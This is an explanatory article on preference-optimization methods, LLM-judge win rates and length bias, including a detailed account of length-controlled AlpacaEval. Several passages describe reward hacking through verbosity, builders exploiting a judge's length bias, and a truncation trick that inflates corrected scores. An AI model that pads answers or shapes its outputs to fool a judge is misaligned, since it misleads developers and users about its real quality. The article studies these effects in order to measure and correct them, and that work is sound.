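# Language-model judges, answer length and the evidence behind reviews of preference optimization

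## What a win rate is and why preference optimization is measured by it

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable and answers like the other less probable. To make a chatbot, developers first train a network to predict the next word over a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference optimization starts from the resulting model, called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

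Many methods now exist for this last step, and survey papers (reviews, for short) compare them. Much of their evidence consists of win rates. A win rate is roughly how often a second language model, acting as judge, picks the trained model's answers over those of a fixed competitor.

### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). The older way to train a model on these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model that gives better answers higher scores, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the SFT model.

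Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model. The ideal outcome of RLHF has a known form: the SFT model's probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Solve that formula for the reward, and the reward of an answer equals a constant times the log of a ratio (the trained model's probability for the answer over the SFT model's), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then do the scoring. Write $d(y)$ for the log ratio of an answer $y$. For one pair, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is

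$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference.

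At the start the two models assign the same probabilities, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22, so moving further can reduce it only a little. With $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.63, so training continues to move the model away from its starting point. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on training.

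Researchers soon began to alter this loss. Six DPO variants recur in reviews:

- IPO (identity preference optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, so that training aims at a fixed gap between the two log ratios.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), the work of Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable and needs no pairs.
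- For ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, added a term that contrasts the odds of the two answers to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which does away with both the reference model and the separate SFT stage.
- CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, devised for machine translation, drops the reference model and adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred answer.
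- R-DPO (length-regularized DPO), from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, puts a length term into the loss, so that pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one count for less.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model, scores an answer by its average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and adds a target margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

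These methods were designed for different reasons. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO was a response to the concern that DPO, by removing the reward model, also removes a restraint on training and may drift towards a model that gives one answer with certainty. CPO was meant to save memory and time, since DPO has to run two models at once. R-DPO and SimPO both explicitly account for answer length, which matters if the measure of success rewards longer answers. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) still introduces the field through IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO.

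### No answer key

Comparing losses cannot show which method is best. IPO's squared error and DPO's logistic loss are on different scales, and a low loss on the training pairs does not show that the model writes better answers. Rafailov and colleagues had a scoring function independent of the loss in only one of their three tasks, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier had supplied the preference labels for that task and could also score the results. No such function existed for summaries of forum posts or for dialogue, so they used win rates, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge.

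Unlike an arithmetic problem, a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good answers, so no simple rule can check them. Measures of word overlap with a reference answer miss most of what makes a post good. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but they don't measure the quality of open-ended answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-13B, which has no chat training, with Alpaca-13B, a fine-tuned model derived from it. The two scored 47.0 and 48.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but 2.61 and 4.53 out of ten when GPT-4 graded their open-ended answers.

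People can choose between two blog posts, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is a language model used in their place. It receives the prompt, one or more answers, and instructions for judging, then generates a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish several formats in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, and two matter here, choosing between two answers and giving a single answer a numerical grade. In early 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues described judging by GPT-4 as "a now standard practice". The pairwise format is a natural fit for preference optimization because the training data are also choices between two answers.

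### The raw win rate

A benchmark of this kind has a fixed list of $N$ prompts and a baseline model, whose answers stay the same whichever model is under test. (The baseline model has nothing to do with the reference model in DPO's loss.) For each prompt the judge sees both answers and yields a probability $p_i$ that the tested model's answer is the better one. The raw win rate is the average, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write as an expected value over prompts:

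$$\text{win rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

In an invented example, a judge gives the tested model's answers to four prompts probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 of being better. The win rate is the average, 60%. Counting victories would give three out of four, or 75%, but the average keeps some information about how close each comparison was. If the model then writes longer answers that are no better, and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.1 to every probability, the win rate rises to 70%. A reader can't tell from the win rate alone that length caused the increase.

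A win rate has meaning only relative to its baseline model. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models in a comparison turns 60% into 40%. Hong and colleagues reported win rates on both versions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The first version compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the second compares them with those of a much stronger GPT-4 model. After ORPO training, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 71.80% on the first version and 6.35% on the second.

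The order of models can change too. Zephyr-α, a model trained with DPO, led the ORPO-trained Llama-2 by 4.5 points on the first version and trailed it by about one point on the second. The one-point gap is within sampling error, so neither model clearly leads on the second version. The judge also changed between versions, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so the new baseline may not be the only cause.

### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

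Three benchmarks supply most of the judged scores for DPO variants.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 500 prompts | 80 two-turn dialogues |
| Baseline model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | none |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | probability that one answer is better | five-point preference, in both orders | grade from 1 to 10 for each turn |
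| Score | raw and length-controlled win rate | win rate from a fitted model | average grade |

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are meant to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca. The software randomizes which answer comes first, to even out any preference for position. It did not at first correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because its developers had found a similar preference in people. Dubois and colleagues write that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model builders could exploit this preference far more than human judges would have allowed. They therefore introduced the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

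Arena-Hard draws on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities such as specificity, domain knowledge and complexity. They discarded low-scoring prompts and took two from each of 250 topics, which left mostly technical problems. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution and then compares the two answers. It does this twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues compute the score by fitting a Bradley-Terry model rather than taking a plain average. The model gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strengths. DPO's derivation uses the same model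 of preference.

The basic Arena-Hard score does not correct for length. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. When they added length and formatting to the statistical model used to compute the scores, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7.

MT-Bench is the oldest of the three and has no baseline model, so its score is a grade rather than a win rate. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model writes a post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The final score is the average of 160 grades. MT-Bench is poor at distinguishing similar models. Li and colleagues compared twenty well-known models and found that MT-Bench gave non-overlapping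 confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

### The first checks against people

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. They had both people and GPT-4 compare summaries from three sources with summaries from a model trained by PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They gave GPT-4 two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary covered the important information better, and the other also asked which was more concise. The win rates, in per cent, were as follows:

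| Summaries from | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, conciseness prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47 | 54 | 58 |
| SFT model | 27 | 32 | 43 |
| PPO with more random sampling | 13 | 12 | 17 |

The sources rank in the same order in all three columns. On individual judgments of the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 to 70% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human judges.

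In the top row, DPO loses narrowly to PPO under the simple prompt, with a win rate of 47%, and wins narrowly under the conciseness prompt, with 54%. The conciseness prompt was added because GPT-4, given the simple one, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It was also used for the main summarization results, where DPO won about 61% of contests against human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. The DPO comparison had 272 human respondents. If GPT-4's figures rest on about as many contests, their sampling error is about three points, and neither 47% nor 54% is far from an even split. Still, in a close contest, changing the wording of the judge's instructions was enough to change the apparent winner, and contests between DPO variants are often close.

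Zheng and colleagues tested judges more systematically, with 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, and about 3,000 votes on the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first-turn verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result probably did the most to make LLM judges respectable. But excluding ties also removes the cases in which GPT-4's verdict was inconsistent when the answers were swapped, and it cuts the number of votes behind the figure from 1,343 to 859. With all votes included, agreement was 66%, against 63% between experts. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for well-matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, a far wider spread than a table of methods applied to one SFT model is likely to contain.

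The same study measured several biases, all in judges from 2023:

- Position. Shown two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 23.8%. All three leaned towards the answer that came first.
- Length. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.7%.
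- Self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were too few to establish a general effect.

GPT-4's good results on padded lists are only limited evidence that it resists length bias. Bare repetition is the easiest kind of padding to spot, and in the DPO study, a judge from the same model family tended to favour longer summaries, which are ordinary text.

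Swapping the order of the answers largely corrects for position bias. Self-preference probably matters less for DPO variants than for commercial chatbots, since methods applied to the same small open model produce models that are equally unlike the judge. Length bias can still distort the comparison, because methods can differ in how long they make a model's answers.

Another result in the MT-Bench paper shows that judged scores can miss differences in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 3,000 selected conversations, which raised its MT-Bench grade from 2.74 to 5.95. A version trained on roughly 77 times as much text got nearly the same grade, 6.00, but scored 47.1 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 37.3 for the first model. The small set of conversations had taught the model a style that GPT-4 graded highly, with little gain in knowledge.

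Gu and colleagues later added to the list of biases. They report that judges tend to favour answers with attractive formatting or certain emotional tones, answers with citations, figures and technical terms, whether or not these are correct, and answers labelled with a famous model's name. They also tested newer judges on 34 items designed to induce a length error. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 91% of the time, DeepSeek R1 94% and o3-mini 82%, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The order of the answers still affected verdicts. When it was reversed, GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in 80% of cases, o3-mini in 75% and DeepSeek R1 in 69%.

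Those judges are well behind current models, and a judge built today may do better in every respect. The published AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores of DPO, SimPO and the other methods would not change, because they record GPT-4 Turbo's preferences.

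## What evidence the published reviews rely on

Published reviews differ in how they use scores from language-model judges. Some print win rates in a table, as Raheja and Pochhi do in a 2026 review that recommends a method based on compiled figures. Others repeat a paper's conclusion, for example that a new method "outperforms DPO", without giving the measurement behind it. Some only classify methods by their losses or training data, which requires no results. A reader who suspects length bias can investigate a printed win rate, for example by looking up the judge and the baseline model, but has no such starting point when a review says only that a method "outperforms" another.

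Most reviews mix these practices, so the distinction fits single passages better than whole papers. Three long reviews illustrate the mixture. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges the literature under seven research questions, such as what the reference model contributes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the part of DPO they change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, covers reinforcement learning as well as DPO. These three reviews are examples of what reviewers do, but they were not sampled systematically and can't show how common each practice is.

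| | Xiao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods arranged by | research question | data, learning framework, constraints, model properties | terms of a common gradient formula |
| Comparison of results | no results table | their own experiment | published results, in an appendix |
| Benchmarks | named for single claims | six checkable benchmarks | listed paper by paper |
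| Judge | named for some claims | no LLM judge in the experiment | named for some claims |
| Length bias | corrections in training, plus one correlation with win rates | corrections in training | bias of judges that supply training labels |
| Ranking of methods | none overall | ORPO named best in two of four setups | repeats one paper's ranking of losses |

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report answer lengths or length-controlled (LC) win rates for the methods they describe. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their own experiment by scoring the methods on tests with known answers.

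All three groups explain why the field needed another review, and none criticizes an earlier one for how its results were judged. Xiao and colleagues found too little on DPO in the existing surveys. Liu and colleagues object mostly to the categories used in earlier reviews. They call those of two surveys simplified and say the research questions of Xiao and colleagues break up the connections between methods. Wang and colleagues think earlier surveys paid too much attention to empirical comparison and too little to the mathematics.

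### One method in three reviews

Pairwise Cringe is a training method that also learns from preference pairs, and all three reviews include it. Wang and colleagues give its equations but no results. For each token in a rejected answer, the loss lowers that token's probability and raises that of another token to which the model assigns high probability. A gate reduces the loss when the preferred answer is already much more probable than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues give the method one sentence, which says that it trains repeatedly on preference data. Xiao and colleagues add that the repeated version outperforms DPO trained in the same repeated way.

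Only the last of these accounts indicates which method is preferable, and it doesn't include the benchmark, judge or margin. If the result is a win rate, readers would also want to know whether the Pairwise Cringe model wrote longer answers than the DPO model.

Reviews can omit the numbers behind a finding. DPO's loss makes the language model act as its own reward model, and Lin and colleagues tested how well this implicit reward model picks the preferred answer on unfamiliar data. Xiao and colleagues report that it generalized less well than a separately trained reward model, with accuracy 3% lower on average across five settings and 7% lower at worst. Liu and colleagues describe the same finding by saying that the implicit reward model "performs poorly" on such data. Few readers would guess from that description that the average disadvantage was a modest 3%.

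### Behind the word "outperforms"

The comparisons that reviewers repeat come from very different kinds of measurement. Some of the methods in the table below need a word of explanation:

- TR-DPO updates the reference model during training.
- sDPO applies DPO in stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next.
- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) takes its preference labels from a language model.
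- UNA trains the model's implicit reward to match scores from people, a reward model or an LLM.

| Repeated claim | Review | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| DPO performs well compared with RLHF | Xiao and colleagues | not stated; partly GPT-4 win rates in the original DPO paper |
| DPO beats methods like PPO, according to the Llama 3 developers | Xiao and colleagues | IFEval, a checkable test of instruction following, among others |
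| TR-DPO outperforms DPO in dialogue and summarization | Xiao and colleagues | not stated |
| DPO outperforms two versions without a reference model | Liu and colleagues | not stated |
| sDPO improves on DPO | Wang and colleagues | multiple-choice tests |
| RLAIF equals RLHF for summaries and helpful dialogue | Wang and colleagues | choices by human labelers |
| UNA outperforms DPO and KTO | Wang and colleagues | not stated |

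None of these claims includes the size of the difference. Length bias threatens them to very different degrees, depending on how the difference was measured. It can't affect a multiple-choice score, and an LLM judge's bias doesn't affect people's choices, although people also have some preference for longer answers. Where the measurement isn't given, readers can't tell how much length bias might have affected the result.

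In their claim about DPO and RLHF, Xiao and colleagues call DPO "empirically stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and cite the papers that introduced DPO and KTO. The evidence in the DPO paper includes the summarization comparison with PPO. People preferred DPO, which gives "performant" some support on that one task, but GPT-4's choice changed with the judging prompt.

The evidence for the Llama 3 claim is less vulnerable to length bias. Xiao and colleagues report that Meta's developers found DPO needed less compute than methods like PPO and performed better, especially on benchmarks like IFEval. IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions, so extra length shouldn't in itself raise the score. But it covers only a small part of what users want from an answer, so it can't support a claim about general quality.

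The claim about TR-DPO is probably based on a win rate, because Liu and colleagues give that as the usual metric for the best-known data sets in the two tasks, Reddit TL;DR for summaries and Anthropic-HH for dialogue. Readers would have to check the TR-DPO paper to find out whether the judge was a person or a model and whether the answers differed in length.

Wang and colleagues report a ranking from the paper on LiPO, a method that learns from ranked lists of answers. LiPO's own loss came first, three losses tied for second, including the pairwise logistic loss, and three others came lower. The comparison with DPO is easy to miss because the ranking doesn't name it. But LiPO scores an answer as $\beta$ times the log ratio between the trained model and the reference model, and with those scores the pairwise logistic loss is DPO's loss. The ranking therefore places LiPO above DPO, again with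 no mention of what was measured.

Missing measurements matter most where findings seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that drop the reference model, including SimPO, and praise the savings in memory and computation. They also cite a study in which ordinary DPO "consistently outperformed" two versions without a reference model. Xiao and colleagues cite the same study for the milder point that the reference model helps keep training stable. A developer can't tell from either review whether the reference model is worth the extra memory and computation. Answer length could well contribute to the disagreement, because Xiao and colleagues also report a finding from the SimPO paper that the log ratio with the reference model can counteract length bias. Models trained with and without a reference model may therefore write answers of different lengths, and a judge with a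 length bias would treat them differently.

New claims of this kind continue to enter the reviews. Wang and colleagues cite UNA in a version dated 2026.

### Which measurements are available

Liu and colleagues list fifteen data sets and benchmarks with a metric for each, which helps show what method papers can report. Nine use accuracy, and one, a test of resistance to harmful requests, uses the attack success rate. The other five use win rates: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic-HH. These five are also closest to ordinary chatbot use, since they involve open-ended requests, conversation or summaries. Most of the accuracy tests cover mathematics, science questions and reasoning.

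The list has no column for the judge. Its column for the source of the data can refer to the source of either the answers or the verdicts. For Anthropic-HH, Liu and colleagues give the source as AI, while Xiao and colleagues describe crowdworkers talking to models and choosing the more helpful and honest of two answers. Both descriptions can be correct, since models wrote the answers and people compared them. The MT-Bench entry is also confusing because it gives the metric as a win rate, though most papers that use MT-Bench report a grade out of ten.

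Reviewers also assess other measures against win rates. Liu and colleagues describe likelihood over-optimization, in which a model improves on a proxy, such as the probability it assigns to good answers, while its "true performance" does not improve. As evidence they cite a finding that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily bring a higher win rate. The finding is useful, but using it as evidence here assumes that the win rate measures true performance. A win rate from an LLM judge is itself a proxy, so a lower loss without a higher win rate could mean that the model failed to improve, or that it improved in ways the judge doesn't reward.

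### What a classification can establish

A reviewer who only classifies methods doesn't depend on any judge. The most ambitious attempt is that of Wang and colleagues, who write the training step of every method in one form. Each step raises or lowers the log probability of the tokens in an answer, and a number called the gradient coefficient sets the direction and strength of the change. With $d(y)$ again for the log ratio of an answer, the coefficients for a preferred answer are

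$$\text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma(-m), \quad m = \beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]$$

$$\text{KTO: } \lambda\beta\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)), \quad z = \beta\, d(y_w) - z_0$$

$$\text{IPO: } -2\left(d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

In KTO, $\lambda$ is a weight for desirable answers, and the reference point $z_0$ is estimated from the average distance between the trained model and the reference model.

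These formulas weight examples differently. Suppose the model strongly contradicts a label, so that $m$ is −4 in DPO and $z$ is −4 in KTO, and take $\lambda = 1$. DPO's coefficient is then about $0.98\beta$, close to its maximum, while KTO's is about $0.02\beta$, so the example has almost no effect on KTO training. When $m$ and $z$ are zero, meaning the model favours neither side, the coefficients are $0.5\beta$ for DPO and $0.25\beta$ for KTO. IPO's coefficient is positive until the gap between the two log ratios reaches $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Beyond that it is negative, so training narrows the gap.

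KTO's smaller update keeps the model from learning a mistake when the label is wrong, but when the label is right and the example is merely difficult, the model misses something it would have learned with DPO. The formulas don't show which case is more common in a given data set, or whether the difference visibly affects the answers. Finding out requires training a model with each method and comparing their answers, which again requires choosing a judge.

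Reviewers also choose how to classify each method, and they classify CPO differently. Xiao and colleagues discuss it mainly under the role of the reference model, which CPO removes. Liu and colleagues put it both there and among methods that combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues put it under "negative reward", their heading for methods that focus on suppressing bad answers. But by their own formula, CPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down. A reader looking for CPO's closest competitors will find a different set in each review.

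Copied mathematics needs checking as much as copied results. R-DPO subtracts a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Solving for the reward in the same way as for DPO puts the following difference inside the logistic function:

$$\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

The plus sign makes a pair count for less when its preferred answer is the longer one. In their table of losses, Xiao and colleagues print the length term with a minus sign. This is probably a transcription error, since their description in words is correct. Training with the printed formula would make length bias worse, because it would require a larger gap in probability when the preferred answer is longer.

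### Length as a fault of training

Both DPO surveys describe length bias as a serious problem, mainly one that arises in training. Liu and colleagues divide the remedies into three groups. Length regularization adds a term to the loss, as in R-DPO. Length normalization divides an answer's log probability by its number of tokens, as in SimPO. Sampling methods change what the model learns from. SamPO, for example, uses a subset of tokens so that the longer answer in a pair doesn't dominate the loss.

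Xiao and colleagues discuss answer length under reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without meeting the goal behind it. They describe many of the same remedies as the other survey, including LIFT-DPO and LD-DPO. LIFT-DPO adds explicit length limits to the prompts and marks a preferred answer as rejected if it exceeds the limit. LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one.

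Xiao and colleagues also cite Yizhong Wang and colleagues' 2023 study *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which found a correlation of 0.96 between models' win rates in head-to-head comparisons and the average number of unique tokens in their answers. If the relationship is linear, differences in unique tokens account for about 92% of the variation in win rates. This doesn't prove bias, because an answer with more distinct words may also contain more information. Xiao and colleagues use the figure only to introduce a training problem, although it concerns evaluation, and they don't discuss what it implies for the claims of superiority that they repeat elsewhere.

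LLM judges appear in these reviews mostly as a source of training data. Xiao and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set that contains four answers from various models to each of about 64,000 prompts, with ratings by GPT-4. They warn that labels of this kind can be no better than the model that produced them. The same caution applies when a GPT-4 model judges the trained model, because a method that learns GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback, including any preference for length, will then score higher for having learned them.

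Wang and colleagues describe methods that use the judge during training. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each from 0 to 5, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. Meta-Rewarding also has the model assess its own judgments, and it includes a correction for length because judges tend to favour verbose answers. In their work on RLAIF, Google researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two results to reduce position bias. Benchmarks that use model judges need the same precautions.

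Evaluations that do not account for length are especially unfair to methods that try to control it. In a hypothetical example, two models write equally good answers, and each would win 40% of comparisons if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Ordinary DPO makes one model wordier, and a judge biased toward longer answers raises its win rate by five points. A length-controlled variant makes the other model more concise, and the same bias lowers its win rate by five points. The raw win rates are 45% and 35%, so a table would show the variant ten points behind. Xiao and colleagues write that R-DPO prevents the exploitation of length while maintaining improvements in quality, and Liu and colleagues write that adding length normalization to DPO improves quality and reduces verbosity. Supporting either claim requires a measure of quality that does not depend on length, but neither group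 says which measure was used.

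## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: estimating the win rate at equal length

To show that a training method improves answers without padding them, developers need a score that does not reward padding. Papers on DPO variants commonly use AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled (LC) win rate for this.

Dubois and colleagues first measured how far a model could raise its raw score just by writing more. They ran six models on the benchmark with the ordinary instructions, with an added request to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary, and with an added request for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline model, so with ordinary instructions it scores 50% by definition. The request for concise answers lowered its raw win rate to 22.9%, and the request for detail raised it to 64.3%. The same model's win rate therefore varied by 41 points on a benchmark where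 DPO variants often differ by two or three.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues collect no new answers or verdicts for the correction. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts that the judge has already given, then use it to predict the verdicts at equal length. For a tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the predicted probability of a win is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big((\ell_m - \ell_b)/s\big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

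where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

- The model term is the difference in general strength between the tested model and the baseline. It is the same for every prompt.
- The length term starts from the difference in length between the two answers, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, and divides it by $s$, the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_m$ sets how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
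- The instruction term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. Each prompt has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and the $\psi$ coefficients set how much that difficulty matters for each model. The baseline might be much stronger on coding than on other tasks, for example.

Fitting takes two passes. The first uses all the models on the leaderboard, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty of each prompt. The second keeps those difficulties and estimates three coefficients for each model separately, from the judge's 805 verdicts on that model. Because the fits are separate, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. Two models with equally long answers can also receive different length corrections, because the judge's verdicts may depend on length more for one than for the other.

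With 128 models, the scheme estimates 1,189 parameters from about 103,000 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues still guard against overfitting with cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients.

The last step sets $\ell_m$ equal to $\ell_b$. Since tanh(0) is zero, the length term disappears, and the LC win rate is the average of what remains:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

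The length-controlled win rate is symmetric, like a raw win rate. Readers can also use the fitted coefficients to predict the result for any pair of models on the leaderboard, and so estimate how the table would look with a different baseline.

In an invented example, a prompt has an instruction term of zero, a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8. The tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or +0.61. The sum is 0.21, which the logistic function turns into a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model looks clearly worse than the baseline instead of slightly better. Before correction, an answer two standard deviations longer would have had a 59% chance, and one three standard deviations longer would have had 60%, so most of the gain comes from the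 first standard deviation of extra length.

### How much the correction changes

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the answers from their verbosity experiment. The table gives each model's lowest and highest score across the three kinds of request, in per cent, and the range between them in points:

| Model | Raw: lowest to highest | Raw: range | LC: lowest to highest | LC: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
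| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

The correction helps most with GPT-4 Turbo, whose range shrinks from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral, whose range shrinks from 11 points to less than one. The range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 falls only from 14 points to 12, and the ranges for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca widen slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity by a normalized standard deviation, which fell from 25% to 10%. This relative measure improved partly because the correction raised most of the scores. Points matter more to a reader who compares two methods by subtracting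 one LC win rate from another, and a change in verbosity can still shift an LC win rate by several points.

Some of the remaining change may be legitimate, because a request for brevity can remove useful content as well as padding, and a good measure should reflect that loss. The experiment can't show how much of the change comes from lost content.

On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers, and hurt open models that had gone through preference training. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with the baseline's 2,049. Its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel trained with DPO was entered with the best of sixteen answers to each prompt. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. It had led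 GPT-4 by 19 points before the correction, but their corrected scores were almost identical. Dubois and colleagues consider the general pattern consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

### Truncated answers and rival corrections

The regression has a weakness that a developer could exploit. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut them to a few characters each, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, the regression attributes the losses to shortness. It then predicts how the model would do if all its answers were as long as the baseline's, which gives an LC win rate of 25.9%.

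They therefore penalize large values of the length coefficient $\phi_m$, a technique known as regularization. The fit then attributes poor results to the model term as far as it can, and only the remainder to length. This lowered the score of the truncated answers to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, with no perceptible effect on ordinary models. Although nobody would deploy a model that truncates its answers, a model that gives a one-line guess where it is weak and a full answer where it is strong would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

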